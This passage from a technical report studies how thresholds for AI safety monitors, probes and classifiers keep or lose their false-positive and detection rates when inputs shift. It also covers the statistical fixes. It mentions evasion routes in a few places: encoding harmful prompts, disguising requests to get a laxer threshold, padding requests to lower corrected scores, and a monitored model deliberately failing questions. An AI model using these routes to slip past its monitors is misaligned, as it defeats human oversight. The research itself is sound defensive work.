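If detection returns to about its old level, the change was a threshold shift. If it stays low, the ranking has got worse, and the monitor needs new training data or a different score. AUROC can also distinguish these cases, but only if the bad and harmless examples both come from the changed inputs. When all scores rise by 1, comparing old bad examples with new harmless ones gives an AUROC of 0.86, even though the ranking is intact.

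The test also fails if the change affects only one kind of case, as Luo, Deng and colleagues showed in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026). Their monitor inserts a few learned vectors into a model's system prompt, measures the model's attention to them, and passes the result to a classifier trained on labelled prompts. When the researchers encoded only the harmful prompts, in base64 or a simple cipher, the monitor's AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89. But a statistic computed from the characters alone reached at least 0.997 on the same prompts, so the monitor may simply have detected the encoding. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, the monitor's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52.

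An operator with only harmless data cannot run this test. They can find out that the false-positive rate has risen, but not what share of harmful inputs the monitor would still catch at a higher threshold.

### Harder questions

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports false-positive rates at two levels of difficulty for Anthropic's classifiers of chemical-weapons requests. These are language models fine-tuned to read the text of prompts and replies, rather than activation monitors, which read the guarded model's internal states. Sharma, Tong and colleagues chose thresholds that blocked as many jailbreaks as possible within several limits on false positives, including 5% on single-message conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. On 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's own service, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by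 only 0.38 percentage points.

The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of mostly school and college exam questions. They flagged 26.05% of those in GPQA, which experts wrote to be difficult even for people with graduate training. Chemistry as a topic explains little of this gap, because on 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat the classifiers blocked only an extra 3.4%. Difficulty may not be the whole explanation either, because GPQA questions also tend to be longer and more specialised.

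At equal robustness to jailbreaks, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer questions from both sets. Sharma and colleagues therefore attribute the false positives mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry. A probe might do better because it reads the activations of the guarded model, which may understand the question well, or worse because a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of those activations. The follow-up work, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), tests linear probes with thresholds set for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat.

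The GPQA and MMLU false-positive rates don't show whether the monitor only needs a new threshold or no longer ranks harmful questions above legitimate ones. Testing that would require harmful questions of matching difficulty. The quirky-model experiments included hard bad cases, but their published results don't include a false-positive rate.

### New sources of data

A change in the source of inputs can raise the false-positive rate even when difficulty plays no obvious part. When Tehabsim and colleagues moved from Dolly prompts to real users' prompts, their reference-bank detector and linear probe both exceeded the 5% target, with the probe flagging 12% to 20% of the harmless prompts. The small size of the calibration set did not explain this, because thresholds based on equally small samples of real users' prompts produced fewer false positives. On Llama 2, the reference-bank detector's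 rate also stayed near 5% on new Dolly prompts.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts lowered the linear probe's false-positive rate to 3–5%. But its average detection rate over twelve kinds of attack fell from 77–95%, depending on the model, to 40–71%. The attacks had not changed, so this is close to the case in which only harmless scores rise. The earlier, lower threshold had caught many attacks but also raised too many false alarms.

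Small changes in the threshold sometimes had a large effect on the detection rate. On Llama 2, the reference-bank detector caught 11% of one family of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The AUROC for that family was 0.942, so the attacks generally scored higher than legitimate inputs, but most of their scores fell just below the stricter threshold.

Phishing classifiers can far exceed their target false-positive rate on new data while still ranking most phishing emails above legitimate ones. *CyberCane* (2026) reports three trained text classifiers with thresholds set for 1% false positives on one pair of email collections. On a different collection, they flagged 20% to 23% of legitimate emails while catching at least 98% of the phishing. With a stricter threshold, which no legitimate validation email exceeded, the best classifier still had a false-positive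 rate of 8.9%, with 97.4% detection. Those two rates imply an AUROC of at least about 0.89. Within a single collection, the classifiers stayed near their 1% target.

The ranking did not hold in a test on models that read both images and text. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, used two benchmarks that pair photographs with safe and unsafe requests. They trained linear probes on one benchmark, set each threshold to flag 5% of that benchmark's harmless cases, and applied the probes to the other. They tested 16 combinations of two models, four layers and two directions of transfer.

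With a target false-positive rate of 5%, probes tested on unseen photographs from the same benchmark had actual rates of 2.2% to 6.7%. Probes moved from one benchmark, VSCBench, to another, MSSBench, flagged 1.7% to 13.6% of harmless cases. Probes moved from MSSBench to VSCBench flagged 55.0% to 79.5%.

Re-setting the thresholds on harmless cases from the new benchmark brought all 16 false-positive rates to between 4.2% and 5.1%. This was almost guaranteed, because each rate was measured on the same cases used to set its threshold. Detection, averaged over layers, was only 6.4% to 14.4%, compared with about 5% for a random score. It was at most 14.8% even with thresholds chosen with full knowledge of the labels. AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67, so the monitors had almost lost the ability to rank harmful cases above harmless ones.

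Zhang and colleagues report detection rates of 34.4% to 88.9% for probes trained on the new benchmark itself. The highest rates come from a split in which 58.5% of MSSBench records reuse a training photograph. On unseen photographs, such probes detected 30% to 41%, still at least twice the rate of the transferred probes.

The ranking failed in both directions, including the one in which the false-positive rate stayed fairly close to 5%. In that direction, an operator who tracked only false alarms would have kept a monitor that detected almost nothing. In both benchmarks, the photograph alone largely reveals the label, so the probes may have learned what hazards look like in one collection of pictures.

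These studies mostly concern detectors trained with labelled harmful examples. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports a more extreme result for an anomaly monitor based on Mahalanobis distance, which flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili examples after a change of language. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the trusted set lowered this to 7.6%, while overall detection of misbehaviour stayed about the same.

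Adding a few examples to the trusted set can have a large effect because Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences in directions where the set varies little. Suppose the set has 1,000 English examples, and Swahili inputs lie 30 standard deviations from their mean in one direction. That direction adds 900 to the squared distance of a Swahili input. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the set increases the variance in that direction and reduces its contribution to about 47.

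### Legitimate work on a dangerous topic

Some harmless requests share a topic with harmful ones, for example when a security analyst asks about malware during an authorised investigation. For *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) assembled 70 pairs of requests to test probes on such cases. Each pair has one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic and in similar wording. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand.

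The probes were trained on a much easier contrast. For each of five language models, Schwarz found the direction from the average activation on 100 ordinary harmless instructions to the average activation on 100 openly harmful requests, and scored new requests along it. Schwarz set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of another 100 harmful requests, to catch about 95% of them, and did not target a false-positive rate.

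On the 70 pairs, the probes caught 94.3% to 100% of the harmful requests and blocked 68.6% to 98.6% of the harmless ones. At the same thresholds, they blocked only 0% to 1.2% of XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. An operator who had tested the probes only on XSTest would have seen almost no false positives.

Thresholds set for a fixed false-positive rate could have done just as badly. Four of the five probes blocked less than 1% of XSTest, so setting their thresholds to flag 1% of it would have lowered them, and these probes would have blocked at least as many of the harmless requests in the pairs.

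AUROC also fell, from at least 0.996 on the easier material to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs, even though the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of them. This can happen because scores also differ between topics. If the harmless and harmful requests score 3 and 5 in one pair and 7 and 9 in another, the harmful request scores higher in each pair, but no single threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

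Schwarz then refitted the thresholds on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest, repeating this until every pair had been tested. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. At the original thresholds, that average works out to 37% to 50%, so refitting reduced the error by between a third and a half.

This average weights both errors equally, but a false-alarm budget is much stricter about false positives. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spreads for harmful and legitimate requests, AUROCs of 0.701 and 0.860 would correspond to detecting only 6% and 21% of the harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate.

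Changing the type of classifier mostly traded one kind of error for the other. Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, trained on the same easy material, blocked 0% to 21.4% of the harmless requests but caught only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful ones. Broader training data seemed to help more. Schwarz fitted two other scores, which account for the covariance of the activations, to 3,008 requests in 43 categories. On the 70 pairs, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones, compared with only 1 of 479 in their calibration data. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear which caused the improvement.

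Classifiers trained on activations from some of the pairs had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on the rest. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the requests, but the probes trained on easier data did not use it. Text-only classifiers also did well after training on the pairs, so some of this information is in the wording. Schwarz built the pairs to be difficult, so the blocking rates do not estimate how often a deployed probe would block real users.

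### New agent tasks

The agent monitor from Gao that exceeded its 10% false-positive target ran in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for agents that use software tools. With the threshold set at the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, it flagged 14 of 75 harmless units, or 18.7% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 29.3%). The probability of such a result by chance is 0.0017, even after allowing for an unlucky calibration set.

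The calibration and test sets contained different user tasks. A monitor that read only text also exceeded the 10% target, with a false-positive rate of 20%, which suggests that the difference in tasks caused the excess rather than something specific to activations.

The activation monitor flagged 14 of the 75 units (18.7%) with the threshold at the fifth-highest of the same 100 scores, but none with the threshold at the second-highest. A uniform rise in scores does not explain this, because under the normal model a rise large enough to produce 18.7% at the lower threshold would produce about 10%, or seven alarms, at the higher one. All 14 flagged units must have scored between the two thresholds, so the new tasks may have produced a cluster of similar scores.

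The test covers one model with seven billion parameters, one type of attack and four software environments. It had 38 bad units, two fewer than Gao's plan required. Each unit combined up to ten attempts at one task, and how far the false-positive rate exceeds its target depends partly on that number. At a 10% target, a monitor that used both text and activations had a false-positive rate of 20% with up to ten attempts per unit. In a later analysis that used one, three or five attempts per unit and set new thresholds, the rate was 11% to 12%.

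In two of Gao's other tests, the false-positive rate stayed below the 10% target. An activation monitor for high-stakes prompts flagged 2.0% of low-stakes ones, and another for predicting refusals flagged 8.7% of requests that a model went on to answer.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

The studies start from different false-positive rates, so their results are easier to compare on a common scale. The last column below gives the rise in scores on harmless inputs, in standard deviations, that would produce each change if those scores were normally distributed and their spread stayed the same.

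| Source | Change in harmless inputs | Rate before | Rate after | Equivalent rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tehabsim and colleagues, reference bank | Curated prompts to real users | 5% | 12–27% | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, probes | VSCBench to MSSBench | 5% | 1.7–13.6% | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, probes | MSSBench to VSCBench | 5% | 55–79.5% | 1.8 to 2.5 |
| *CyberCane*, text classifiers | One set of emails to another | 1% | 20–23% | 1.5 to 1.6 |
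| Sharma and colleagues, text classifiers | MMLU to GPQA chemistry | 1.5% | 26% | 1.5 |
| Schwarz, probes on two Mistral models | XSTest to same-topic requests | 0.4–1.2% | 97–99% | 4.4 to 4.6 |

Real scores are not exactly normal, and Gao's result shows that a normal model can fit them badly. As a rough guide, though, a rise of one or two standard deviations in the mean score is not unusual when harmless inputs come from a new source. If the threshold was set for a 0.1% false-positive rate, a rise of 1.5 standard deviations would increase that rate to 5.6%, which is 56 times the target.

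Thresholds generally kept their intended false-positive rate when new harmless cases came from the same source as the calibration cases. When the source changes, it is harder to predict whether the rate will rise or fall, since the same two benchmarks gave very different rates depending on which one was used for calibration.

The studies conflict over whether a new threshold is enough. Luo and colleagues conclude that a monitor's threshold fails before its ranking of inputs does. When they applied their monitor to WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak-style prompts, AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850. The F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are true, fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Adjusting the threshold using labelled WildJailbreak prompts raised F1 only to 0.664.

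Part of that loss came from a different proportion of harmful prompts, which affects F1. When Luo and colleagues reweighted both datasets to contain equal shares of harmful and harmless prompts, a threshold chosen on the original data gave an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, and the best possible threshold gave 0.796. The fall in F1 is therefore weaker evidence of a threshold shift than it first appears. How well the monitor ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones also depended on the final classifier. Averaged over the changed datasets, AUROC was 0.75 with the researchers' main classifier, but only 0.55 and 0.64 with two linear ones.

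Luo and colleagues also found a threshold that became too strict on new data. It was set using only harmless prompts and worked well on the original data, but it caught only 3% of harmful prompts on WildJailbreak. A threshold chosen with knowledge of the new data would have caught 25%. An operator would not have seen a surge in false alarms.

The kind of change may explain much of the disagreement between studies. Paraphrasing or translating a prompt keeps its meaning, so harmful and harmless scores may move together and leave much of the ranking intact. The photographs in a new benchmark can show different hazards from those a probe has learned, and harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones are closer to them. Both changes can damage the ranking. The studies also differ in their models, monitors and measures, so this explanation is untested.

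## Adjusting the threshold for a change that can be described in advance

An operator often knows in advance roughly how inputs will change. For example, a company may plan to offer its general chatbot to chemistry students, or to let a coding agent work on whole repositories instead of single files. The company can then adjust the monitor before launch.

### Calibration cases from the new domain

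The simplest remedy is to collect harmless examples of the new kind of input, score them with the frozen monitor, and set the threshold on those scores. The earlier sample sizes still apply, so a 1% target at 95% confidence needs at least 299 independent harmless cases from the new domain. Confirming that they are harmless would take about 15 hours at three minutes per case.

Setting a very high threshold on the old inputs is a poor substitute for adjusting it to the expected change. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail on replies from two models. The guardrail compares texts for similarity and does not read activations. At the calibrated threshold, it flagged none of the 192 harmless calibration replies from either model. When the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. For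 the model with 15 false alarms, raising the threshold to the calibrated level had also cut detection from 11 of 19 bad cases to 1.

Setting a threshold on the right inputs can lower detection a lot, as it did in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested probes on 344 harmful requests that a model refused when they were blunt but answered when worded more softly. Thresholds that flagged 1% of one pool of harmless prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a harder pool. After Karne reset the thresholds on the harder pool, a linear probe caught 18 of the 344 requests instead of 74, and an attention probe caught 16 instead of 85.

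### Separate thresholds for separate groups

The false-positive rate of a single threshold depends on the mix of harmless inputs. Suppose 90% of harmless inputs are routine and never raise an alarm, while the other 10% are hard and raise one 10% of the time. The overall false-positive rate is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 10% = 1%. If hard inputs grow to half of harmless inputs, the rate becomes 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 10% = 5%, even though the monitor scores every input as before.

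The operator can calibrate a separate threshold for each group of inputs. If each group then has a 1% false-positive rate, the overall rate is 1% whatever the mix. Statisticians call this method Mondrian conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes it as assuming exchangeability only within each group.

The next table compares the options when half of the inputs are hard. The scores are invented and follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless inputs average 0 if routine and 2 if hard, and bad inputs average 4 if routine and 5 if hard.

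| Threshold | False positives, routine | False positives, hard | False positives, overall | Detection, routine | Detection, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 3.28 | 0.05% | 10% | 5% | 76% | 96% |
| One threshold reset to 1% overall, 4.05 | under 0.01% | 2% | 1% | 48% | 83% |
| Hard-input threshold for everyone, 4.33 | under 0.01% | 1% | 0.5% | 37% | 75% |
| Separate thresholds, 2.33 and 4.33 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 95% | 75% |

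Applying the hard-input threshold to every input cuts detection on routine inputs from 76% to 37%. Using separate thresholds instead raises it to 95%, because routine inputs then have their own share of the false-alarm budget. Detection on hard inputs is 75% either way, because the scores of harmless and bad inputs overlap more there.

Each group needs its own calibration set. Ten groups with a 1% target need at least 299 harmless cases each, or 2,990 in total, for 95% confidence in each threshold separately. To be 95% confident that all ten meet the target, the operator can allow each threshold a 0.5% chance of missing it, which raises the minimum to 528 cases per group, or 5,280 in total. If a group makes up only 0.5% of requests, the operator would have to sample about 60,000 requests at random to find 299 from that group, so it is better to collect that group's cases directly.

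### When the group has to be guessed

A system usually records an input's length and which product it came from, but rarely its difficulty, so the operator may have to guess the group with a classifier. Misclassifying a hard harmless input as routine makes a false positive much more likely. In the example, such an input has a 37% chance of exceeding the routine threshold of 2.33. If the classifier sends 5% of hard inputs to the routine group, and its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's score, the false-positive rate on hard inputs rises from 1% to 2.8%.

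Running the same classifier on the calibration cases and setting a threshold for each guessed group accounts for these mistakes, but the false-alarm rates then depend on the mix of inputs again. If hard inputs rise from 10% to half of traffic, their share of the guessed-routine group rises from about 0.6% to 4.8%, and a threshold calibrated for a 1% false-alarm rate in that group on the old mix gives 2.4%.

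An attacker can also exploit the groups. If they disguise a routine harmful request as a hard one, its threshold rises from 2.33 to 4.33, so a score of 4 no longer triggers the alarm. The operator should therefore assign groups using something that a user cannot easily change, or test how well the monitor catches disguised requests.

An operator who can't identify the group reliably can use the highest group threshold for everyone. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) does this for a detector that checks whether a text came from a particular watermarked model. On one model, a threshold calibrated only on the model's unwatermarked text flagged about 0.9% of such text but 4.1% to 4.7% of text from three other sources that should not be flagged, including human writing. Using the highest of the four sources' thresholds kept the false-alarm rate for each source near the 1% target and modestly reduced detection.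 The reduction was small because the four sources had similar average scores and differed mainly in spread. In the invented example, where the averages differ by two standard deviations, the same rule produces the results in the third row of the table.

### Weighting the calibration cases

If the calibration set already contains some of the expected inputs, but in the wrong proportions, the operator can reuse it by giving some cases more weight. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, worked out how to do this for conformal methods. The weight is a density ratio:

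w(x) = how common x is among new harmless inputs / how common x is in the calibration set

Here x can be the whole input or a summary of it, such as its subject and length. If hard inputs were 10% of the calibration set and will be half of traffic, each hard case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each routine case gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The ordinary conformal p-value counts the calibration scores at least as high as the new score s. The weighted version adds up their weights instead:

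p = (w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over calibration cases with sᵢ ≥ s) / (w(x) + sum of all w(xᵢ))

If the weights are correct, raising an alarm whenever p is at or below the target rate α keeps the false-positive rate on new harmless inputs at or below α. As with unweighted p-values, this guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. It also covers only the overall rate in the new mix, so hard inputs can still have a higher false-positive rate than routine ones, as in the second row of the table.

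Sometimes the operator knows the density ratio exactly. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) gives the example of a fraud team that deliberately includes more women in its reference set of normal transactions. The team chose the sampling rates, so it can correct for them.

Otherwise, the operator can estimate the ratio with a classifier:

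1. Collect a sample of the expected inputs. They need no labels of harm, though bad cases among them will distort the weights.
2. Train a classifier to tell these inputs from calibration cases.
3. If the classifier gives an input a probability q of being one of the new ones, use q/(1 − q) as its weight.

An input with q = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with q = 0.5 gets a weight of 1. If the samples differ in size, all the weights are off by the same factor, which cancels in the formula.

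Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on predictions of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They built intervals that should miss the true value 10% of the time. After they changed the mix of test cases, unweighted intervals missed 17.8% of the time. Weighting reduced this to 9.2% with the true ratio and 9.0% with an estimated one.

The wing data had only five input variables, whereas a monitor may read thousands of activations. With thousands, a classifier may separate old inputs from new ones almost perfectly, which pushes the weights towards zero or infinity. Even with five, one type of classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, and the researchers had to cap its probabilities at 0.99. A cap keeps the calculation stable but undercorrects for inputs whose true weight is higher than the cap allows.

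Computing weights from one or two known features is often easier. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a case where a change in people's ancestry changes their genetic measurements. If the measurements within each ancestry are distributed as before, the ratio for ancestry alone is enough. An operator could weight by subject and length, but only if scores for inputs of the same subject and length still have the same distribution. Weighting by subject would not have helped with the chemistry questions in Anthropic's tests, because the classifiers flagged far more of the harder set.

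Errors in the weights grow when one test covers a batch of cases. In *ConfHIT*, Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun (2026) use weighted p-values to judge whether a batch of computer-generated molecules contains at least one that works. They note that the same test could detect an outlier in a batch. The weight for a batch is the product of its members' weights, so if each of ten weights is 10% too high, the product is about 2.6 times its correct value.

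### How many cases the weights leave

Large weights mean that a few cases determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb for how many equally weighted cases the set is worth is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

With equal weights, this is the number of cases. The table gives results for 1,000 calibration cases when half of the new inputs will be hard.

| Hard cases in the calibration set | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Lowest possible p-value for a new hard input |
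|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 360 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 10 | 190 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 4.8% |

In the wing experiment, weighting made the miss rate vary more from one calibration set to another. Tibshirani and colleagues found almost the same variation when they used no weights and cut the calibration set to the effective sample size of the weighted set.

The last column of the table shows a second problem. The new input's own weight appears in the numerator of its p-value, so even a score above every calibration score cannot give a p-value below w(x)/(w(x) + Σw). With only ten hard cases, a monitor with a 1% target would never flag a hard input. The monitor can therefore miss bad inputs, because a classifier may give one a large weight just because it looks unlike the calibration set.

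Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, a study from March 2026, measured the cost in small samples. They compared several kinds of p-value on nine standard anomaly-detection datasets, none of which involved language models, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. One dataset of breast tumour measurements had 178 cases for fitting and calibration. The share of anomalies detected there was:

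| Type of p-value | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 0% |
| Randomised | 44% | 9% |
| Smoothed | 39% | 35% |

The randomised version multiplies the new input's weight by a random number between 0 and 1. This removes the lower limit on the p-value but, like random tie-breaking, makes some alarms depend on chance. The smoothed version uses the smoothing described earlier for very low rates. It kept most of its detection power but has no guarantee in finite samples. Every version, with or without weights, found all the anomalies in a dataset of 1,482 cases where they were easy to detect.

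Hennhöfer and Preisach split each dataset at random, so the harmless cases in both parts had the same distribution and there was no shift to correct. The experiment therefore measures how much detection is lost by estimating weights, but not how much weighting would help under a real shift. An operator who uses weighting without being sure that the mix will change could lose detection and get no benefit in return.

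Weighting also leaves the quality of the score unchanged. Jin and Candès tested weighted p-values on records of a bank's marketing calls, treating the rare successful calls as outliers. The false discovery rate stayed under control whether they trained the score on both kinds of call or only on unsuccessful ones, but the score trained only on unsuccessful calls found far fewer of the successful ones. Anomaly monitors have the same disadvantage compared with probes, because they too are trained on only one kind of input.

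Within a batch, weighted p-values can depend on each other in ways that break the usual proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Jin and Candès designed a replacement procedure that restores the guarantee. On the bank data, using it instead of Benjamini–Hochberg changed at most five of about 3,700 decisions.

### Inputs that never occur in the calibration set

If the calibration set contains no hard inputs, their density ratio is 0.5/0, which is undefined. Weighting only changes how much existing cases count, so it can't use routine scores to show how hard inputs would score. Hennhöfer and colleagues state the formal condition that every kind of input that can occur after deployment must have some chance of occurring in the calibration data.

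The quirky-model experiments violate this condition by design, so an operator who had calibrated a threshold on the easy questions could not have used weighting to adjust it for the hard ones.

A classifier used to estimate the weights can hide the fact that the calibration set has only easy questions. If its probabilities are capped, it still gives every calibration case a finite weight, with the largest weights going to the hardest of the easy questions. The resulting p-values look normal but depend on the guess that hard questions would score like those. Two warning signs are a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones almost perfectly and a large share of new inputs with a higher estimated weight than any calibration case. The operator then has to collect harmless hard questions, and even a few dozen would show whether they score far above the old threshold.

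### Bounds without exchangeability

Barber and colleagues ask how wrong a conformal method can be when nobody knows the density ratio. Before seeing the data, the operator gives each calibration case i a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with more weight for cases that probably resemble the new inputs. For independent cases, the result in terms of false alarms is

false-positive rate ≤ α + 2 · Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

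Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution that produced calibration case i and the distribution of new harmless inputs. The ε in the earlier limit of α + ε is measured the same way. If every calibration case comes from the same old distribution, the earlier limit is tighter. The new limit is more useful when some cases, such as recent ones, are closer to the new inputs than others.

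Suppose harmless inputs drift slowly, so that the distance grows by at most ε with each case further back. The operator can multiply the weight by a factor ρ just below 1 for each step back, and the bound then becomes α + 2ε/(1 − ρ). Barber and colleagues tried such weighting on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, with ρ = 0.99 and intervals that should miss 10% of the time. The miss rate was 14.8% without weights and 11.0% with them.

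The bound is much less useful for strict thresholds because it adds the penalty for drift to the target instead of multiplying the target by it. Discounting old cases faster reduces the penalty, but it also leaves fewer effective cases, which raises the smallest possible p-value, about 1 − ρ. With the best choice of ρ, the lowest false-positive rate that the bound can guarantee while still allowing alarms is about 2√(2ε). The distance can therefore grow by at most 1/3,200 per case for a 5% guarantee, and by at most 1/8,000,000 for a 0.1% guarantee.

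To compute the bound, the operator needs the distances dᵢ and cannot learn them from calibration data alone. Barber and colleagues note that a rough idea of the drift is enough to choose sensible weights. They also prove a version of the bound that uses distances between scores instead of inputs, so a new topic that leaves the scores unchanged adds no penalty. But estimating those distances requires scores from new harmless cases, and an operator with enough of these could calibrate on them directly. For inputs that do not resemble the calibration set, Barber and colleagues say that no method can guarantee the rate without further assumptions.

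### Correcting the score for length or difficulty

The operator can also change the score so that harmless inputs of every length or difficulty score alike. For length, the method is to predict the average harmless score m(z) and its standard deviation v(z) at each length z, and then use

corrected score = (s − m(z)) / v(z)

The operator fits m and v on one set of harmless inputs and sets the threshold on another. If the spread is constant, the correction is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each length, but it needs fewer examples because those at one length also improve the estimates for nearby lengths.

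Suppose scores on harmless inputs average 2 at 100 tokens, 3 at 1,000 and 4 at 10,000, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. A threshold of 4.33, set for 1% false positives at 100 tokens, flags 37% of harmless inputs at 10,000. A threshold of 2.33 on the corrected scores flags 1% at every length. At lengths beyond those used to fit m and v, the correction assumes that the trend continues.

The correction can also make bad inputs look normal. Suppose a monitor uses the highest token score, and a harmful 100-token request scores 5, which is corrected to 3 and raises an alarm. A user who pads the request with 9,900 harmless tokens may leave the highest score at 5, but the corrected score falls to 1, which is too low to raise an alarm. Correcting for difficulty has a further problem because difficulty can't be measured directly. If the operator estimates it from how often the monitored model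 answers correctly, a model that deliberately fails will make a question look hard and so receive a larger correction.

Evidence on correcting scores for a shift comes from a different kind of detector, which judges whether a language model saw a text during training. In *Calibrating Post-Training Feature Shifts for LLM Data Contamination Detection* (2026), the correction cleared 90 of 201 false positives linked to shifts in the detectors' features. The original and corrected detectors both had thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, so other texts must have become false positives. The benefit was therefore better detection at the same false-positive rate, which the paper also reports.

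### Fitting the monitor to broader data

For an anomaly monitor, the operator can add harmless examples of the new kind to the trusted set and refit, as in the earlier Swahili example. Refitting also changes the scores of English inputs. Suppose a bad English input lies 8 standard deviations from the original average in the direction that separates the two languages. That direction added 64 to the input's squared Mahalanobis distance before the refit, but adds only about 3 afterward. If the input stood out in no other direction, the monitor would miss it. Fitting a separate average and covariance matrix for each language would avoid this, but requires enough examples of each.

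Broader training data can also harm a trained classifier. Karne fine-tuned a text-based safety classifier on harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect wording. It then caught 98% of the harmful requests that the target model answers, up from 24%, but it also flagged more harmless text. Adding difficult harmless prompts from a standard benchmark undid all the improvement on outside tests, because the classifier learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harmlessness. Harmless requests in the same three wordings worked better and removed the false positives on indirect wording. After Karne also added harmless examples containing alarming words and changed the training objective, the classifier caught 89% of the answered requests and kept its gains on outside tests.

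An operator who refits a monitor has to recalculate the threshold and also retest detection on every kind of bad case, including kinds the change was not meant to affect. Tehabsim and colleagues swapped some of the malicious examples in their detector's reference bank and recalibrated the detector after each swap. They found that better detection of one family of jailbreaks sometimes came with worse detection of others.

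## Checking and re-setting the threshold after deployment

Many changes in legitimate inputs cannot be described in advance. After launch, an operator sees scores and alarms but very few labels, and has to work out from these whether the threshold still gives the intended false-positive rate.

### What unlabelled traffic can show

Suppose the service with 1,000,000 requests a day starts raising 20,000 alarms a day instead of 10,000. Either of two changes could produce this increase. Harmless requests may have changed, doubling the false-positive rate to 2%. Or the rate may still be 1%, and bad requests may have risen from 10 a day to about 12,700, of which the monitor catches 80%.

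Looking at every score instead of only the alarms does not settle the question. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, describe unlabelled data as a mixture:

F = (1 − ν)G + νH

Here F is the distribution of today's traffic, H is a known distribution (for a monitor, that of harmless requests at calibration), G is the distribution of everything else, and ν is the share of today's traffic that comes from H. The operator can measure F and H but has no sample of G. If ν = 90% fits the data, so does 80%, because the operator can move 10% of the traffic from H's share to G's without changing F.

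Comparing today's scores with the calibration scores gives an upper limit on ν, the share of today's traffic that comes from the old distribution H. If half the calibration scores are below 2 but only 40% of today's scores are, at most 80% of today's traffic can come from H, so at least 20% is new. Sanderson and Scott show that ν can be recovered exactly if G, the distribution of the new traffic, contains no share of H. Even an exact ν would not show how much of the new traffic is misconduct, because G would also include legitimate new users, such as a class of chemistry students.

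*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar limit for classifiers. In its example, the same unlabelled data fit either a change in the inputs or a change in how common each class is, and the classifier's error rate differs between the two. No method can estimate the error correctly in both cases without assuming which one applies. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) notes that without examples of the contaminating class, looking for contamination amounts to testing whether two samples differ. The checks below that don't use labels are all tests of that kind. They can show that something has changed, but labels are needed to identify the change.

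### Charting the alarm rate

The easiest check is a daily count of alarms. With 1,000,000 independent requests a day and a 1% alarm rate, the count has a standard deviation of about 100, so a day with more than 10,300 alarms, three standard deviations above the expected 10,000, is very unlikely to be chance. With 10,000 requests a day, the same limit is 130 alarms against an expected 100. Real requests come in clusters from the same users and vary by day of the week, so an operator should base the limits on past variation instead of this calculation.

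Separate charts for each product, language or input length can reveal changes that are not visible in the total. In the earlier example, a new field makes up 0.5% of requests, and the monitor flags 40% of those. In the smaller service, this adds about 20 alarms a day, which is within normal variation. But on a chart of that field alone, the operator would see about 20 alarms from 50 requests.

A fall in alarms also needs investigating. Even a steady number of alarms can hide a loss of detection, as it would have in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

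### Testing whether the scores have changed

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of scores, such as last month's and this month's. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each set that lies below that score. The result is the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 scores in each set, a gap above about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level.

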